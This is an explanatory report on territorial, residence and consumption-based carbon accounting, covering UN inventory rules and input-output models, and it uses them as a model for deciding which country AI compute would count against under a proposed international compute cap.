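# Territorial and consumption-based carbon accounting as a model for attributing AI compute to countries

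## What would have to be counted, and against whom?

Carbon accounting measures greenhouse gas emissions and assigns them to a country, a company or a product. There are two main ways to assign them to countries. Territorial accounting, often called production-based accounting in the literature, counts emissions against the country where they occur. Consumption-based accounting counts them against the country whose residents buy the final goods, wherever the goods are made.

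Anyone who wants to limit AI compute faces a similar choice. AI compute means both the capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. The chips can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer in a third, so an agreement to cap them would have to specify which country they count against.

### Inventories and targets

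A national greenhouse gas inventory records what a country emitted in each calendar year and what its forests and soils removed from the air. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, requires its parties to submit one at least every two years. The first was due by the end of 2024, according to *National Inventory Reports*, a guidance page from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). All parties follow the 2006 guidelines of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

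*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), in an update of that handbook, sets out the basic concepts. An inventory covers emissions within the national territory and in offshore areas under the country's jurisdiction. Compilers sort the sources into sectors (energy, industrial processes, agriculture and land use, waste) and estimate the emissions of each gas. To add the gases together, they convert them into tons of CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a hundred years. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping are reported separately, outside the national total. These shared concepts are meant to make countries' inventories comparable and to prevent "double counting or omissions".

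An inventory limits emissions only when a target sets a maximum for its total. The United Kingdom writes its targets as five-year caps, and the UK government's *Carbon budgets* puts the cap for 2038–42 at 535 million tons, about 87 percent below the 1990 level. That allows an average of 107 million tons a year, compared with the 371 million the country emitted in 2024. A target also defines which emissions count as the country's. The UK government's *Annual statement of emissions for 2023* counts only emissions from UK territory, whereas the budgets from 2033 onward also include a UK share of international aviation and shipping.

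### One steel beam, two ledgers

Suppose a mill in country A releases two tons of CO2 in making a steel beam, and a builder in country B uses the beam in a house. Both accounting methods count the same two tons, but territorial accounting assigns them to A, where the mill released them, while consumption-based accounting assigns them to B, because a household there buys the house.

Either rule works as long as every country uses the same one. Suppose country A makes a beam that is used in country B, and making it produces two tons of emissions. If A counts by consumption and B counts by territory, neither country reports those emissions. If the rules are swapped, both countries report them, and the world total is four tons instead of two.

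A middle way, the residence principle, counts an activity against the country where the company or person carrying it out is based, wherever the activity takes place. If a shipping line based in country C carries the beam from A to B, the ship's emissions count against C.

These accounts can give very different totals. The British statistics office (ONS, 2025) puts UK emissions in 2022 at 405 million tons by territory, 500 million by residence and 740 million by consumption. The residence figure is higher than the territorial one partly because it includes British airlines and shipping operators abroad. The consumption figure adds the emissions that went into imports and leaves out those that went into exports. Between 1990 and 2022, the territorial total fell by about half, but the consumption total fell by only a fifth. ONS suggests that this may reflect a shift from manufacturing to services,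 with more goods coming from abroad.

Other rich countries show the same pattern as Britain. *Consumption-based accounting reveals global redistribution of carbon emissions*, a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute, calculates that net imports rose from 2 percent of rich OECD countries' consumption-based emissions in 1992 to 16 percent in 2010. A government that counts only emissions within its territory can therefore meet a target while some of the emissions behind its residents' purchases move abroad.

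Consumption-based totals need a model of world trade, though. Defra's *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026) points out that no country has to report them officially. Only the territorial total counts toward UK targets.

### Chips, data centers and rented hours

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Developers use these chips for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit data, and for inference, which means running the finished model. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", much as climate statisticians convert methane into CO2-equivalents.

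A data center is the building that supplies the chips with power, cooling and network connections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that about 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and that a hundred fit into a 12-meter shipping container. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 chips of a newer Nvidia type by December 2025, on more than 200 megawatts.

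Few AI users own the chips they use. They rent them over the internet from cloud companies and pay by the GPU-hour, or chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The customer can be on a different continent from the chips. This trade is large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

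Four parties then have some claim to "have" the compute. The host is the state where the chips are, the owner is the company that owns them, the operator is the company that runs the data center, and the renter is the customer that directs the computation. One firm may fill several of these roles, and a technology company that uses its own chips in its own data center in its home country fills all of them except host. But the roles can also be split among parties from different countries. For example, a Singaporean company could run a data center in Malaysia that holds chips owned by a Japanese company and rented by a Chinese developer.

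Ordinary statistics on AI compute already mix these roles. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US share of the world's high-performance AI compute at about 75 percent in 2025, and Google's share of global AI computing power at about a quarter. The US share is based on where the chips are hosted and Google's on who owns them, so a Google chip in Finland would add to Google's share but not to the US share.

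Governments have begun to consider who rents compute. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Three things a cap could limit

"A cap on compute" can mean at least three different limits. Two of them use the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication.

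| The cap limits | Unit | Nearest carbon counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The stock of chips | Number of chips, or their combined speed in FLOP per second | A limit on how many power plants a country may have |
| The chip-hours used in a year | One chip working for one hour | A limit on tons emitted in a year |
| The size of one training run | Total FLOP in the run | A ban on any single project above a certain size |

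The three are only loosely related, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 700,000 chip-hours. That would take about a month on 1,000 chips or seven hours on 100,000.

Suppose a country with 100,000 H100s accepts a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. Its chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year, enough for more than 1,200 runs just under the limit, and it could keep buying chips. A cap on yearly use has the opposite problem, because it restricts total use but not the size of a run. An allowance of 10 million chip-hours would be tiny for such a country, yet a developer could use all of it on one run fourteen times the 10^24 FLOP limit.

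Only the yearly cap resembles a carbon budget, since both limit a flow over time, but it is also the one that nobody seems to have proposed.

### Who has proposed a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafted a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The most detailed text since then is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would approve and monitor those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Any group of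 chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same plan and specifies that running existing AI systems would stay legal.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals, four of which name thresholds. The bans on single training runs start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two proposals add a ceiling on processing speed, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second, which is roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Two would cap chip production, which would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips. Five would require reports on how much compute is in use, which is the closest any of them comes to an inventory. None of the thresholds is measured in chip-hours per year, and none is an allowance for a particular country.

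As of December 2026, no binding cap of any of these kinds exists between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as being at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal is missing.

The two leading AI powers have agreed to something much narrower. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.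 The US Treasury secretary's account of the deal, carried by AsiaOne, includes no limit on chips or training.

### Counted twice, or not at all

If such a cap set a ceiling for each country, the total would depend on how each country counted its chips. For example, 10,000 chips might be hosted in one country, owned by a company in a second and rented by a firm in a third. If the host country counts chips on its soil, the owner's country counts chips its companies own and the renter's country counts chips its firms use, these chips add 30,000 to the world total. If the host country instead counts only chips its own companies own, and the other two count only chips on their own soil, no country counts them. A government under a ceiling has a strong incentive to choose the rule that gives it the lowest count, so chips seem more likely to go uncounted than to be counted more than once.

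How much harm overcounting and undercounting do depends on the type of cap. Under national ceilings, both matter, because overcounting burdens a country unfairly and undercounting gives it room to expand. A flat ban on large training runs needs no national totals, so having three states police the same run would only be a nuisance. But a run that every state considered another state's responsibility would defeat the ban.

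In principle, double counting can be avoided if everyone follows the same rule, even an unintuitive one. For example, when a British power station burns imported wood, the CO2 counts against the country that harvested the trees, as a loss from its forests. ONS gives double counting as the reason for this rule.

The choice of rule for compute also depends on what information is available. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Its catalog of data centers gives the location of only 15 percent. That catalog focuses on large sites, and a determined search would surely find more, but it is currently easier to learn from public records who owns an AI chip than where it is. For carbon, by contrast, the territorial figure is easier to produce, since ONS says emissions inside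 the UK's borders are simpler to measure than those embedded in its imports.

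## Why do UN climate inventories count emissions where they occur?

The 1992 climate convention requires every party to submit a national inventory of its emissions, but the article that sets this requirement doesn't define which emissions are national. The definition comes from the IPCC's inventory handbook. In *Reporting Guidance and Tables*, a chapter of the 2006 edition, Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova (2006) instruct countries to count greenhouse gases released or absorbed "within national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". This includes emissions from oil and gas platforms in those waters.

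The 1996 edition had nearly the same sentence, with "administered" territories added, according to a course page from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute. In December 1996 the convention's scientific advisory body required industrialized countries to use that edition for their inventories from 1998 onward, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (1997). In 2013 the parties moved those countries to the 2006 edition in a published UNFCCC decision. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, the territorial definition now applies to both rich and poor countries. The first review of those rules is due by 2028, according to the text published by Transparency Partnership.

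The definition of a country's territory still varies from treaty to treaty. The European Environment Agency's *European Union CO2 emissions* (2013) lists the differences at the time. Denmark included Greenland and the Faroe Islands in its reports under the climate convention, only Greenland under the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that set targets for industrialized countries), and neither in its reports to the EU. Britain included Bermuda and the Cayman Islands in its convention inventory but not in its EU one.

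### The case for counting by territory

The most practical argument for counting emissions where they occur is that the data already exist. When the UNFCCC secretariat (1996) compared ways of counting traded electricity, it noted that every industrialized country collected figures on fuel consumption and that the IPCC had a method for converting them into emissions. The method works because the carbon in a fuel largely determines how much CO2 it releases. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel, for example, releases about 3.2 kilograms of CO2. Statisticians can therefore multiply tons of fuel by an emission factor instead of measuring emissions at the chimney.

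Fuel data also allow a check on the national figure, because it can be calculated in two ways. Chen and Brauch (2021), in *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice*, explain that compilers can start from either the country's total energy supply or surveys of the fuel each sector uses. For the United States in 2018, the results differed by only 1.6 percent. But Chen and Brauch also found that totals for Germany's steel industry differ significantly depending on which permitted method the compiler picks, and the European Environment Agency cites an estimate that CO2 figures can be off by more than 50 percent in some countries with unreliable fuel statistics.

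A second argument is that a government can license, tax or close a power station on its own soil but has no such authority over a plant abroad, whoever buys the output. UNFCCC's *Methodological issues* (1996), a companion to the electricity note, lists several tests for assigning transport emissions, and the first is whether the country could control the emissions it would have to answer for. The argument works well for fixed sources but is weaker for mobile ones. The secretariat itself thought that an airline's home country might be well placed to make the airline burn less fuel worldwide.

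Territorial totals also add up to a world total with little coordination. Two states seldom have jurisdiction over the same place, so a ton emitted there enters one inventory. Consumption-based totals would add up too if every country used the same model and trade data, but territorial totals do so even if governments never compare their figures. The high seas are an exception because they belong to no country, which is one reason inventories list fuel for international flights and shipping separately.

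Finally, a government can complete a territorial inventory without foreign data. To count the emissions behind its imports, it would have to know how factories abroad made the goods and what fuel those factories burned. There was no precedent for this in 1996, when, according to the UNFCCC companion note, no sector's emissions were assigned by tracking individual people or goods.

### Who answers for exported electricity?

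Electricity was an early problem case because large amounts of it cross borders and its emissions depend on which plant generated it. In 1993 the Nordic countries exchanged 18 billion kilowatt-hours, about 5 percent of what they generated. Norway got more than 99 percent of its power from dams, while Denmark got about 97 percent from thermal plants, many of them burning coal. Norway and Sweden sold surplus power in wet years and bought power from abroad in dry years, so Denmark's emissions fell when its neighbors had more rain.

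Denmark dealt with this by adjusting its figures. For 1990, the base year for inventories, it added the emissions its own plants would have produced if they had generated the power it imported. According to the UNFCCC companion note, this made a difference of about 12 percent to Danish CO2 emissions. A higher starting point makes any given percentage cut easier to reach. To the extent that the imports were hydropower, the adjustment also added emissions that no plant had produced.

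Other countries treated traded electricity differently. The Netherlands included net imports in its projection for 2000 but assigned no emissions to them, and Switzerland left the emissions from traded electricity out of its projections. The secretariat warned that these inconsistent methods could lead countries to count some emissions twice and miss others.

It considered letting the importer do the counting alone and dropped the idea, since an importer cannot tell which plants produced its power unless the exporter provides the information. Two options remained:

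- Under the generator option, a country counts everything its power plants emit, including the emissions from power it exports.
- Under the bilateral agreement option, the two countries agree on the emissions behind the traded power. The importer adds them to its inventory and the exporter subtracts them.

Suppose country A burns coal to generate one terawatt-hour of electricity for country B, releasing roughly a million tons of CO2. A reports those emissions under the generator option, while B reports them under a bilateral agreement, and the world total is the same either way.

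The generator option needed no new data and no negotiation, but the country using the power did not have to account for its emissions, and an exporter might find its own target harder to meet. The bilateral option corrected this. It also suited countries that wanted to share a target, and the UNFCCC note cites a study in which a joint target combined with power trading significantly lowered the cost of cutting emissions in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. But nobody had a method for estimating emissions in another country, and the parties would have had to settle seven questions:

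1. How should they calculate the emissions behind traded power?
2. What data does the calculation need?
3. Do those data exist and, if not, how should countries collect them?
4. Should countries do the calculation for every trade, every month or every year?
5. How should they calculate the emissions from power lost in transmission, and how should they divide them?
6. What happens when a trade involves more than two countries?
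7. Should projections of national emissions include future trades?

Calculating the emissions from traded electricity is difficult because the result depends on which plants are counted. An exporter might generate 100 terawatt-hours, 80 from nuclear plants and 20 from coal, and emit 20 million tons, an average of 0.2 million tons per terawatt-hour. But if the nuclear plants run at full power anyway and the exporter burns extra coal to supply its foreign customer, each exported terawatt-hour causes 1 million tons of emissions. An importer that uses the average counts only a fifth of the emissions its purchase caused. The world total is still correct if both countries use the same figure. If the exporter subtracts 1 million tons and the importer adds only 0.2 million, 0.8 million tons go uncounted.

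Electricity trades through several countries also posed a data problem, because the statistics available to the secretariat recorded where power entered or left a country, which was not necessarily where people used it.

### How the generator option prevailed

The parties never held a direct vote between the two options. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the preparation of national communications by Annex I Parties* (July 1996) let countries adjust for electricity trade if they showed both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. At the advisory body's December meeting, the US delegate complained about ad hoc adjustments and wanted countries to count emissions where they generated the power, with trade data as a supplement. Australia and New Zealand also preferred unadjusted figures, while Denmark wanted to keep reporting both, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental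 talks.

The advisory body concluded that countries had to submit inventories without adjustments and should report any adjustments separately. It left the allocation of electricity emissions for further work and asked the secretariat for a paper on it. Three years later, a draft of the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the preparation of national communications* (1999) ruled out inventory adjustments for "trade patterns of electricity".

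The generator option probably prevailed because it was already in place. The IPCC method started from the fuel a country burned at home, so a government that followed it was using that option even if it had never considered the matter. Replacing it would have required answers to seven questions and a set of agreements between neighboring countries.

Australia remarked at the December meeting that electricity was part of the general issue of trade in carbon-intensive commodities. If electricity had received a special rule, exporters of aluminum or steel would presumably have asked for one too. Countries later used paired entries of this kind under the Paris Agreement, but for sales of emission cuts.

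### Exceptions within the territorial rule

The handbook does not always follow physical location. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues list several special cases:

| Source of emissions | Country that counts them |
|---|---|
| Fuel for road vehicles | The country where the end user buys the fuel |
| Fuel for coastal and deep-sea fishing | The country that delivers the fuel |
| Leaks from a pipeline that crosses a border | Each country, for the stretch on its territory |
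| Leaks from an underground CO2 store that crosses a border | The country where the CO2 went into the ground |
| Nitrous oxide formed when airborne nitrogen settles on land or water | The country that released the nitrogen |
| International flights and shipping | None; countries report the fuel separately |
| Military operations under the UN Charter | None |

The handbook counts emissions from road and fishing fuel where the fuel is sold or delivered, which a government can observe, rather than where it is burned. Nobody measures how much diesel each foreign truck burns on a country's roads, but fuel sales are easy to count.

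Counting fuel where it is sold introduces some error. Suppose a Polish haulage firm's truck takes on 500 liters of diesel in Germany and burns all of it in France. The truck emits about 1.3 tons of CO2 in France, but those emissions count toward Germany's total. According to the 1996 handbook, such errors should be small. That may be true for most countries, though Statistics Netherlands' explanatory note *IPCC guidelines* states that the office has no figures on how much fuel motorists on Dutch roads buy across the border. Some EU countries calculate traffic emissions from distance driven or fuel used on their territory when they report under a separate air-pollution treaty, according to the European Environment Agency, so a country can have two different totals for the same traffic.

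### The residence principle

National environmental accounts follow the residence principle, so they would assign the Polish truck's emissions to Poland, where the haulage firm is based. The principle comes from the UN's system for combining environmental and economic statistics. EU law requires member states to report such accounts. The European Environment Agency calls them the "production perspective", which is easy to confuse with "production-based accounting", another name for territorial accounting.

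These accounts let statisticians compare emissions with economic output. If a shipping company's worldwide earnings count toward its home country's economy, then that economy's emissions per euro earned must include those from the fuel the company's ships burn abroad. In practice, statisticians start with the territorial inventory, add what residents emit in other countries, and subtract what non-residents emit within the country.

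A company is resident in a country if it has had its economic interest there for more than a year, regardless of its nationality or who owns it. A Japanese carmaker's factory in Britain is therefore a British resident, and its emissions count as Britain's under both principles. The same would hold for a data center that a foreign company runs through an established local subsidiary. The two kinds of account differ mainly in where they assign emissions from ships, aircraft, trucks, tourists and other sources that move.

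Residence accounts have not replaced UN inventories, even though they have standard methods, which consumption-based accounts lacked when the European Environment Agency compared the approaches. The agency says international environmental law accepts only the territorial perspective for a country's emissions and its efforts to cut them.

### Do importers get off too lightly?

The main objection to the territorial rule is that it makes importers' emissions look low by assigning the emissions from traded goods to exporters, as the British figures suggest. The secretariat acknowledged this problem for electricity in 1996, and the Montreal Economic Institute, a think tank, makes the same complaint about industrialized countries that relocate production to emerging economies. The EU's figures are consistent with this objection, since its territorial CO2 emissions fell by 15 percent between 1990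 and 2011, while the European Environment Agency found a rising trend in its consumption-based emissions. The agency cautioned that better data could widen or narrow the gap.

One reply is that the exporting country can require a cleaner furnace, whereas the importer can only buy less, buy elsewhere or tax the product at the border. This is a good reason to make the exporter responsible for regulating the furnace, but a weaker one for making it bear the whole cost. Who should bear that cost is a separate question of fairness.

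Another reply is that the problem lies in incomplete targets. If every country had a firm cap on its territorial emissions, a steel mill that moved abroad would have its emissions counted against the new host's cap, and the world total would stay within the combined limit. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only industrialized countries had such caps, so production could move to countries without them. The Paris Agreement asks all parties for targets, but many of these do not limit total emissions, so the reply only partly applies today.

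Defenders of the rule can also point out that consumption-based figures depend on territorial ones. Statisticians convert the territorial inventories into residence accounts and then use trade data to trace the emissions to buyers, so errors at each stage carry over into the next. Countries would therefore need territorial inventories even if targets applied to consumption, but this doesn't determine which of the two totals a target should limit.

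The secretariat's solution was to keep one common method and let countries publish other accounts beside it. Denmark could keep calculating what its emissions would have been without imported power. The 1999 draft called such adjustments important for tracking trends and judging national policies, but they stayed out of the inventory.

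## How are consumption-based emissions calculated, and how far do the models agree?

Consumption-based emissions are hard to calculate because few goods are made entirely in one country. A Swedish household may buy a German-built car that contains Chinese steel, and the Chinese mill may have burned Australian coal. Swedish trade records show only a car imported from Germany.

Statisticians calculate consumption-based emissions with a multi-regional input-output (MRIO) model, a table of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry. By combining this table with each industry's emissions, they can trace emissions along the supply chain to the final buyer.

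### A world with two industries

A simple example is a world with two countries and one industry in each. Goods are measured in billions of dollars and emissions in millions of tons of CO2.

| | Needed to make one unit in industry 1 | Needed to make one unit in industry 2 | Final purchases in country 1 | Final purchases in country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods from industry 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40 | 21 |
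| Goods from industry 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 41 |

The first two columns of numbers form a matrix, A, which shows the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output. To make $1 billion of goods, industry 1 uses $0.2 billion of its own output and $0.3 billion of industry 2's. The last two columns are final demand, y, meaning what households, governments and investing firms buy for their own use rather than as inputs to other products. Industry 1 emits 0.2 million tons per billion dollars of output, and industry 2 emits 1.0 million. These two numbers form the list f.

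The first step is to find how much each industry has to produce. Final buyers in the two countries together want 61 from each industry, but the industries also need goods from each other:

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 61

x₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 61

In matrix form this is x = Ax + y, which rearranges to x = (I − A)⁻¹y. Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The solution is an output of 90 for industry 1 and 110 for industry 2.

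Multiplying output by emissions per unit gives the territorial totals. Country 1 emits 0.2 × 90 = 18 million tons and country 2 emits 1.0 × 110 = 110 million, so the world emits 128 million.

The last step is to split these emissions by final buyer. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹, known as the Leontief inverse after the economist Wassily Leontief, makes this possible:

| | Per unit of industry 1's goods sold to a final buyer | Per unit of industry 2's goods sold to a final buyer |
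|---|---|---|
| Output needed from industry 1 | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Output needed from industry 2 | 0.49 | 1.31 |

A final buyer who spends $1 billion on industry 1's goods leads to $1.31 billion of production in industry 1 and $0.49 billion in industry 2. The resulting emissions are 0.2 × 1.31 + 1.0 × 0.49, or about 0.75 million tons. Making the goods themselves emits only 0.2 million tons. Making the inputs adds 0.34, making the inputs to those inputs adds 0.13, and all earlier stages add 0.08. For industry 2's goods, the same calculation gives 1.34 million tons per billion dollars.

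Country 1's consumption-based emissions are then 40 × 0.754 + 20 × 1.344, or about 57 million tons. Country 2's are 21 × 0.754 + 41 × 1.344, or about 71 million. The full split looks like this:

| | For buyers in country 1 | For buyers in country 2 | Territorial total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted in country 1 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 18 |
| Emitted in country 2 | 45.9 | 64.1 | 110 |
| Consumption-based total | 57.0 | 71.0 | 128 |

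Country 1 is responsible for 14 percent of the world's emissions by territory and 45 percent by consumption.

The example also shows that "imported emissions" can mean either emissions released abroad or emissions from producing imported finished goods. Of country 1's 57 million tons, 45.9 million (80 percent) were released abroad, but the finished goods its residents imported account for only 26.9 million (47 percent). The rest of the foreign emissions came from inputs that industry 1 bought from industry 2.

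Both columns of totals sum to 128, but they could do so even if the split between countries were wrong. Suppose a statistician mistakenly records $5 billion of country 1's purchases from industry 2 as country 2's. Country 1's total falls 12 percent, from 57.0 to 50.3 million tons, and country 2's rises by the same tonnage, so the world total is still 128.

### The main databases

Real MRIO tables have the same structure but are much larger. A conference draft by Kilian, Owen and Hoekstra (2024), in *Comparing Emissions Embodied in Imports from Four Global MRIO Databases*, lists the coverage of four that researchers and governments currently use:

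| Database | Main builders | Countries and regions | Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIOBASE | A mainly academic European group | 49 | 163 |
| FIGARO | Eurostat, the EU's statistics office | 46 | 64 |
| GLORIA | A mainly academic group including the University of Sydney | 164 | 120 |
| ICIO | OECD | 67 | 45 |

GLORIA's table has nearly 20,000 combinations of country and industry, which makes almost 400 million possible transactions between them. No statistics office records most of these, so model builders have to estimate them, and their methods differ.

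The models disagree partly because of their emissions data. Model builders need emissions by industry, but national inventories sort them by source. An inventory might give a single figure for diesel burned on the roads, which the builders must divide among haulage firms, supermarkets, farmers and households. Converting territorial figures to the residence principle can add to the differences. Moran and Wood (2014), in *Convergence Between the Eora, WIOD, EXIOBASE, and OpenEU's Consumption-Based Carbon Accounts*, suspected that this conversion explained one database's outlying figure for Luxembourg, where private citizens do a lot of trade across the border.

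Trade data are usually less detailed than domestic data. *The UK's hidden carbon footprint*, from ESCoE, a British research center on economic statistics, explains that UK accounts cover transactions between domestic industries well. For imports, the accounts record how much industries, households and government spend but lack much of the detail needed to estimate the emissions. The model also allocates emissions in proportion to spending. If a carmaker pays $600 for a ton of steel and a builder pays $900 for an identical ton, the model assigns the builder 50 percent more of the mill's emissions.

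The number of industries matters because the model treats everything within an industry as the same product. Suppose a country's metal industry earns half its revenue from raw steel, at 1.8 kilograms of CO2 per dollar, and half from tools, at 0.2 kilograms. A database with a single metal industry uses the average of 1.0, so it assigns a country that imports only the tools five times the CO2 emitted in making them. Electricity has a similar problem, since a wind farm and a coal plant sell the same product. *EMERGING-E* (Huo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer MRIO model that separates renewable electricity from other electricity.

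Finally, the table has to balance. Each industry's output must equal the sum of its inputs, including wages and profits, and one country's exports must equal another's imports. Raw statistics rarely meet these conditions. If an exporter reports sales of $100 million and the importer reports purchases of $110 million, the builder has to change at least one figure. Moran and Wood point out that the several methods of balancing a table don't all lead to the same solution.

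### Moran and Wood's comparison

Moran and Wood wanted to know whether these models were reliable enough for setting environmental policy. They compared CO2 footprints for 41 countries in 2002 across the four databases named in their title, three of which are not in the table above. Two of the databases covered only 2000 or 2004, so they scaled those results to 2002.

They expected most of the disagreement to come from the emissions data. To test this, they ran each model twice, first with its own emissions data and then with a set of national territorial totals shared by all the models, a step they called harmonization. Each model still divided those totals among industries in its own way.

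Harmonization brought the models' results much closer together for the largest economies. Before harmonization, results for the United States were up to 10 percent away from the average of all models, and those for China nearly 25 percent. Afterward, results for both countries were within 5 percent of the average. No two models differed by more than 10 percent for the United States, China, India and many other major economies, and the largest gaps between models for Germany, Japan and the UK were about 8 to 12 percent.

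But the test didn't support their hypothesis. With identical national emissions, the largest gap between any two models was still roughly 5 to 30 percent, depending on the country. The remaining differences had to come from the economic tables or how each model divided emissions among industries.

How closely the models seem to agree depends heavily on the measure used. For Russia, the highest result was more than 30 percent above the lowest, but every model was within 15 percent of the average.

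Moran and Wood also used Monte Carlo analysis, adding random errors to the tables and recalculating the footprints many times. In their example, Australia, errors in final demand (who buys the finished goods) changed the result much more than equally large errors in the trade between industries. Figures for large transactions tend to be more reliable than those for small ones. Based on British data, Moran and Wood assumed a typical error of about 5 percent for a transaction of €1 billion and 39 percent for one of €1 million. This may partly explain why the models agreed better on large economies than on small ones.

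### Newer databases

These results describe an older generation of databases. The 2024 draft by Kilian and colleagues compared the four current databases for 2010 to 2018, after grouping their data into 43 countries, a "rest of the world" region and 36 industries. Its findings for total footprints resemble the earlier ones. China, the United States, India and the rest-of-the-world region make up over 68 percent of the global footprint, and the typical gap between two databases for these four areas averaged about 7 percent.

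The databases agreed much less on imports. Imported emissions made up 23 percent of the world's consumption-based emissions in EXIOBASE, 27 percent in GLORIA, 46 percent in ICIO and 47 percent in FIGARO. For individual industries, most pairs of databases typically differed by more than 100 percent.

A twofold gap in the imported share is surprising when the totals are so close, and part of it may come from definitions. FIGARO and ICIO gave much higher emissions for electricity and basic metals than the other two databases, and much lower ones for construction. This pattern would be expected if some results were sorted by the industry that released the CO2 and others by the product the final buyer bought. Power stations and smelters release a lot of CO2, but much of what they make goes into other products, such as buildings. In the two-country example, a similar change of definition moved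 the imported share from 80 to 47 percent without changing any emissions. This explanation is only a guess, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the draft's import figures.

*Quantifying the impacts of multi-regional input–output data on emissions from imports* (Kilian, Owen and Hoekstra, 2026) reports that estimates of imported emissions are highly similar across the four databases for most countries, including the ten largest economies. The estimates differ more for some countries that import a high proportion of their emissions, and there the choice of database can significantly affect policy decisions. The databases also point to the same industries as priorities for climate policy, even where their estimates of those industries' emissions differ.

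However, agreement between the databases is limited evidence that they are accurate, because they all rely on national accounts and emissions inventories. If a country underreports its coal use, the error could appear in all four. Comparing the databases reveals only the errors introduced in building them.

### Levels and trends

Whether a gap of 10 percent matters depends on the use. The 2024 draft includes yearly figures for Australia from two databases:

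| Australia's consumption-based CO2, million tons | 2010 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGARO | 451 | 402 | −10.8% |
| GLORIA | 407 | 362 | −11.1% |

FIGARO's figure is about 11 percent higher in both years, but the two databases show almost the same percentage cut. A target to reduce emissions by 10 percent from 2010 would have been met under either database, but FIGARO's figure would have exceeded a fixed ceiling of 380 million tons, while the other database's would not.

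Moran and Wood found that the trends in their models generally agreed, so they thought consumption-based figures could be used alongside domestic ones to assess progress. They thought an absolute limit on emissions would require more consistency between models for most countries, "at least for legal recourse". They also found that the difference between models was often larger than the change from one year to the next. In the Australian data, FIGARO shows an increase from 2016 to 2017 and GLORIA shows a decrease, so the direction of a single year's change can depend on the database.

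The same concern would apply to a compute cap that relied on modeled data, because a cap is an absolute limit.

### The largest importers and exporters

The most recent figures for the largest economies come from the Traded Emissions Tracker, a website by the European Climate Foundation and the consultancy Matière. *Beyond the Border* (Oger, 2026), a briefing from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, uses it to compare China, the United States and the EU in 2023. The figures cover all greenhouse gases, in billions of tons of CO2-equivalent. The territorial totals for China and the United States are calculated from percentages in the briefing.

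| | Territorial | Consumption-based | Difference | Territorial, tons per person | Consumption-based, tons per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.5 | 14.1 | −1.4 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| United States | 5.9 | 6.9 | +1.0 | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| EU | 3.3 | 4.0 | +0.7 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

China is by far the largest net exporter of embodied emissions. It accounts for 27 percent of the emissions embodied in the world's exports, and Russia is second with 7 percent. But China is also the largest importer before exports are subtracted, at 1.62 billion tons, just ahead of the United States at 1.61 billion. Its factories buy a lot of foreign materials and its residents buy a lot of foreign goods.

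On the tracker's figures, China's share of world emissions falls only from about 31 percent by territory to 28 percent by consumption, and China remains the largest emitter under both methods. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts China's territorial share of fossil CO2 at 32 percent.

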